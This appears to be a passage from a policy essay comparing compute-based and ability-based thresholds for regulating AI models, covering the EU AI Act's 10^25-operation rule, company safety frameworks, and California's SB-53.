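The main advantage of the EU's approach is that it can apply before training starts. At that point a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need, but can't test abilities the model doesn't have yet. If the estimate passes 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the rules may also cover models that a company uses only internally. That matters for AI research because a model can speed up the development of its successors without ever being sold.

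However, computing becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Abilities that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, so a new model could have them and stay far below the threshold. Meanwhile, many models that are no longer among the most advanced would be above it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising the threshold would keep the strictest rules focused on the most advanced models, but more models with older dangerous abilities would fall below it. The Commission could still designate those models individually if they were general-purpose and had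 an equivalent impact.

Training compute also doesn't reflect the harness, which can make the same model much more autonomous. The Commission can use the factors in Annex XIII to account for this, but only if it looks at how people are using the model.

Thresholds for specific abilities are tied more closely to harm. A company that finds a model is very good at hacking can restrict access to it, whatever the model's general ability. But such thresholds depend on good tests, and they cover only the abilities that someone thought to list. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, from 2023, but dropped the category in the 2025 version. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. An unusually persuasive model may therefore trigger safeguards at one company but not at another.

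Companies also set these thresholds themselves and can change them. They know their models better than regulators do, but a strict threshold may delay a profitable product. Aguilera Briones asks who benefits from a definition of AGI, and the question applies equally to these thresholds.

Lawmakers can use generality to decide which developers must investigate their models, and specific dangers to decide what those developers look for. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB-53) does roughly this. It covers models that are designed for "generality of output", adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with weapons or escaping its developer's control. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists similar dangers, but also asks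 developers of the most advanced models to look for others, so they are less likely to miss an ability that the code doesn't list.

This combination still misses dangerous narrow systems. The drug-design program that proposed toxic molecules would not count as general-purpose under the EU's definition, and it came from a small company that the frontier developers' safety frameworks don't cover. To cover such programs, a regulator would need a separate rule based on what they can design, regardless of what else they can do.
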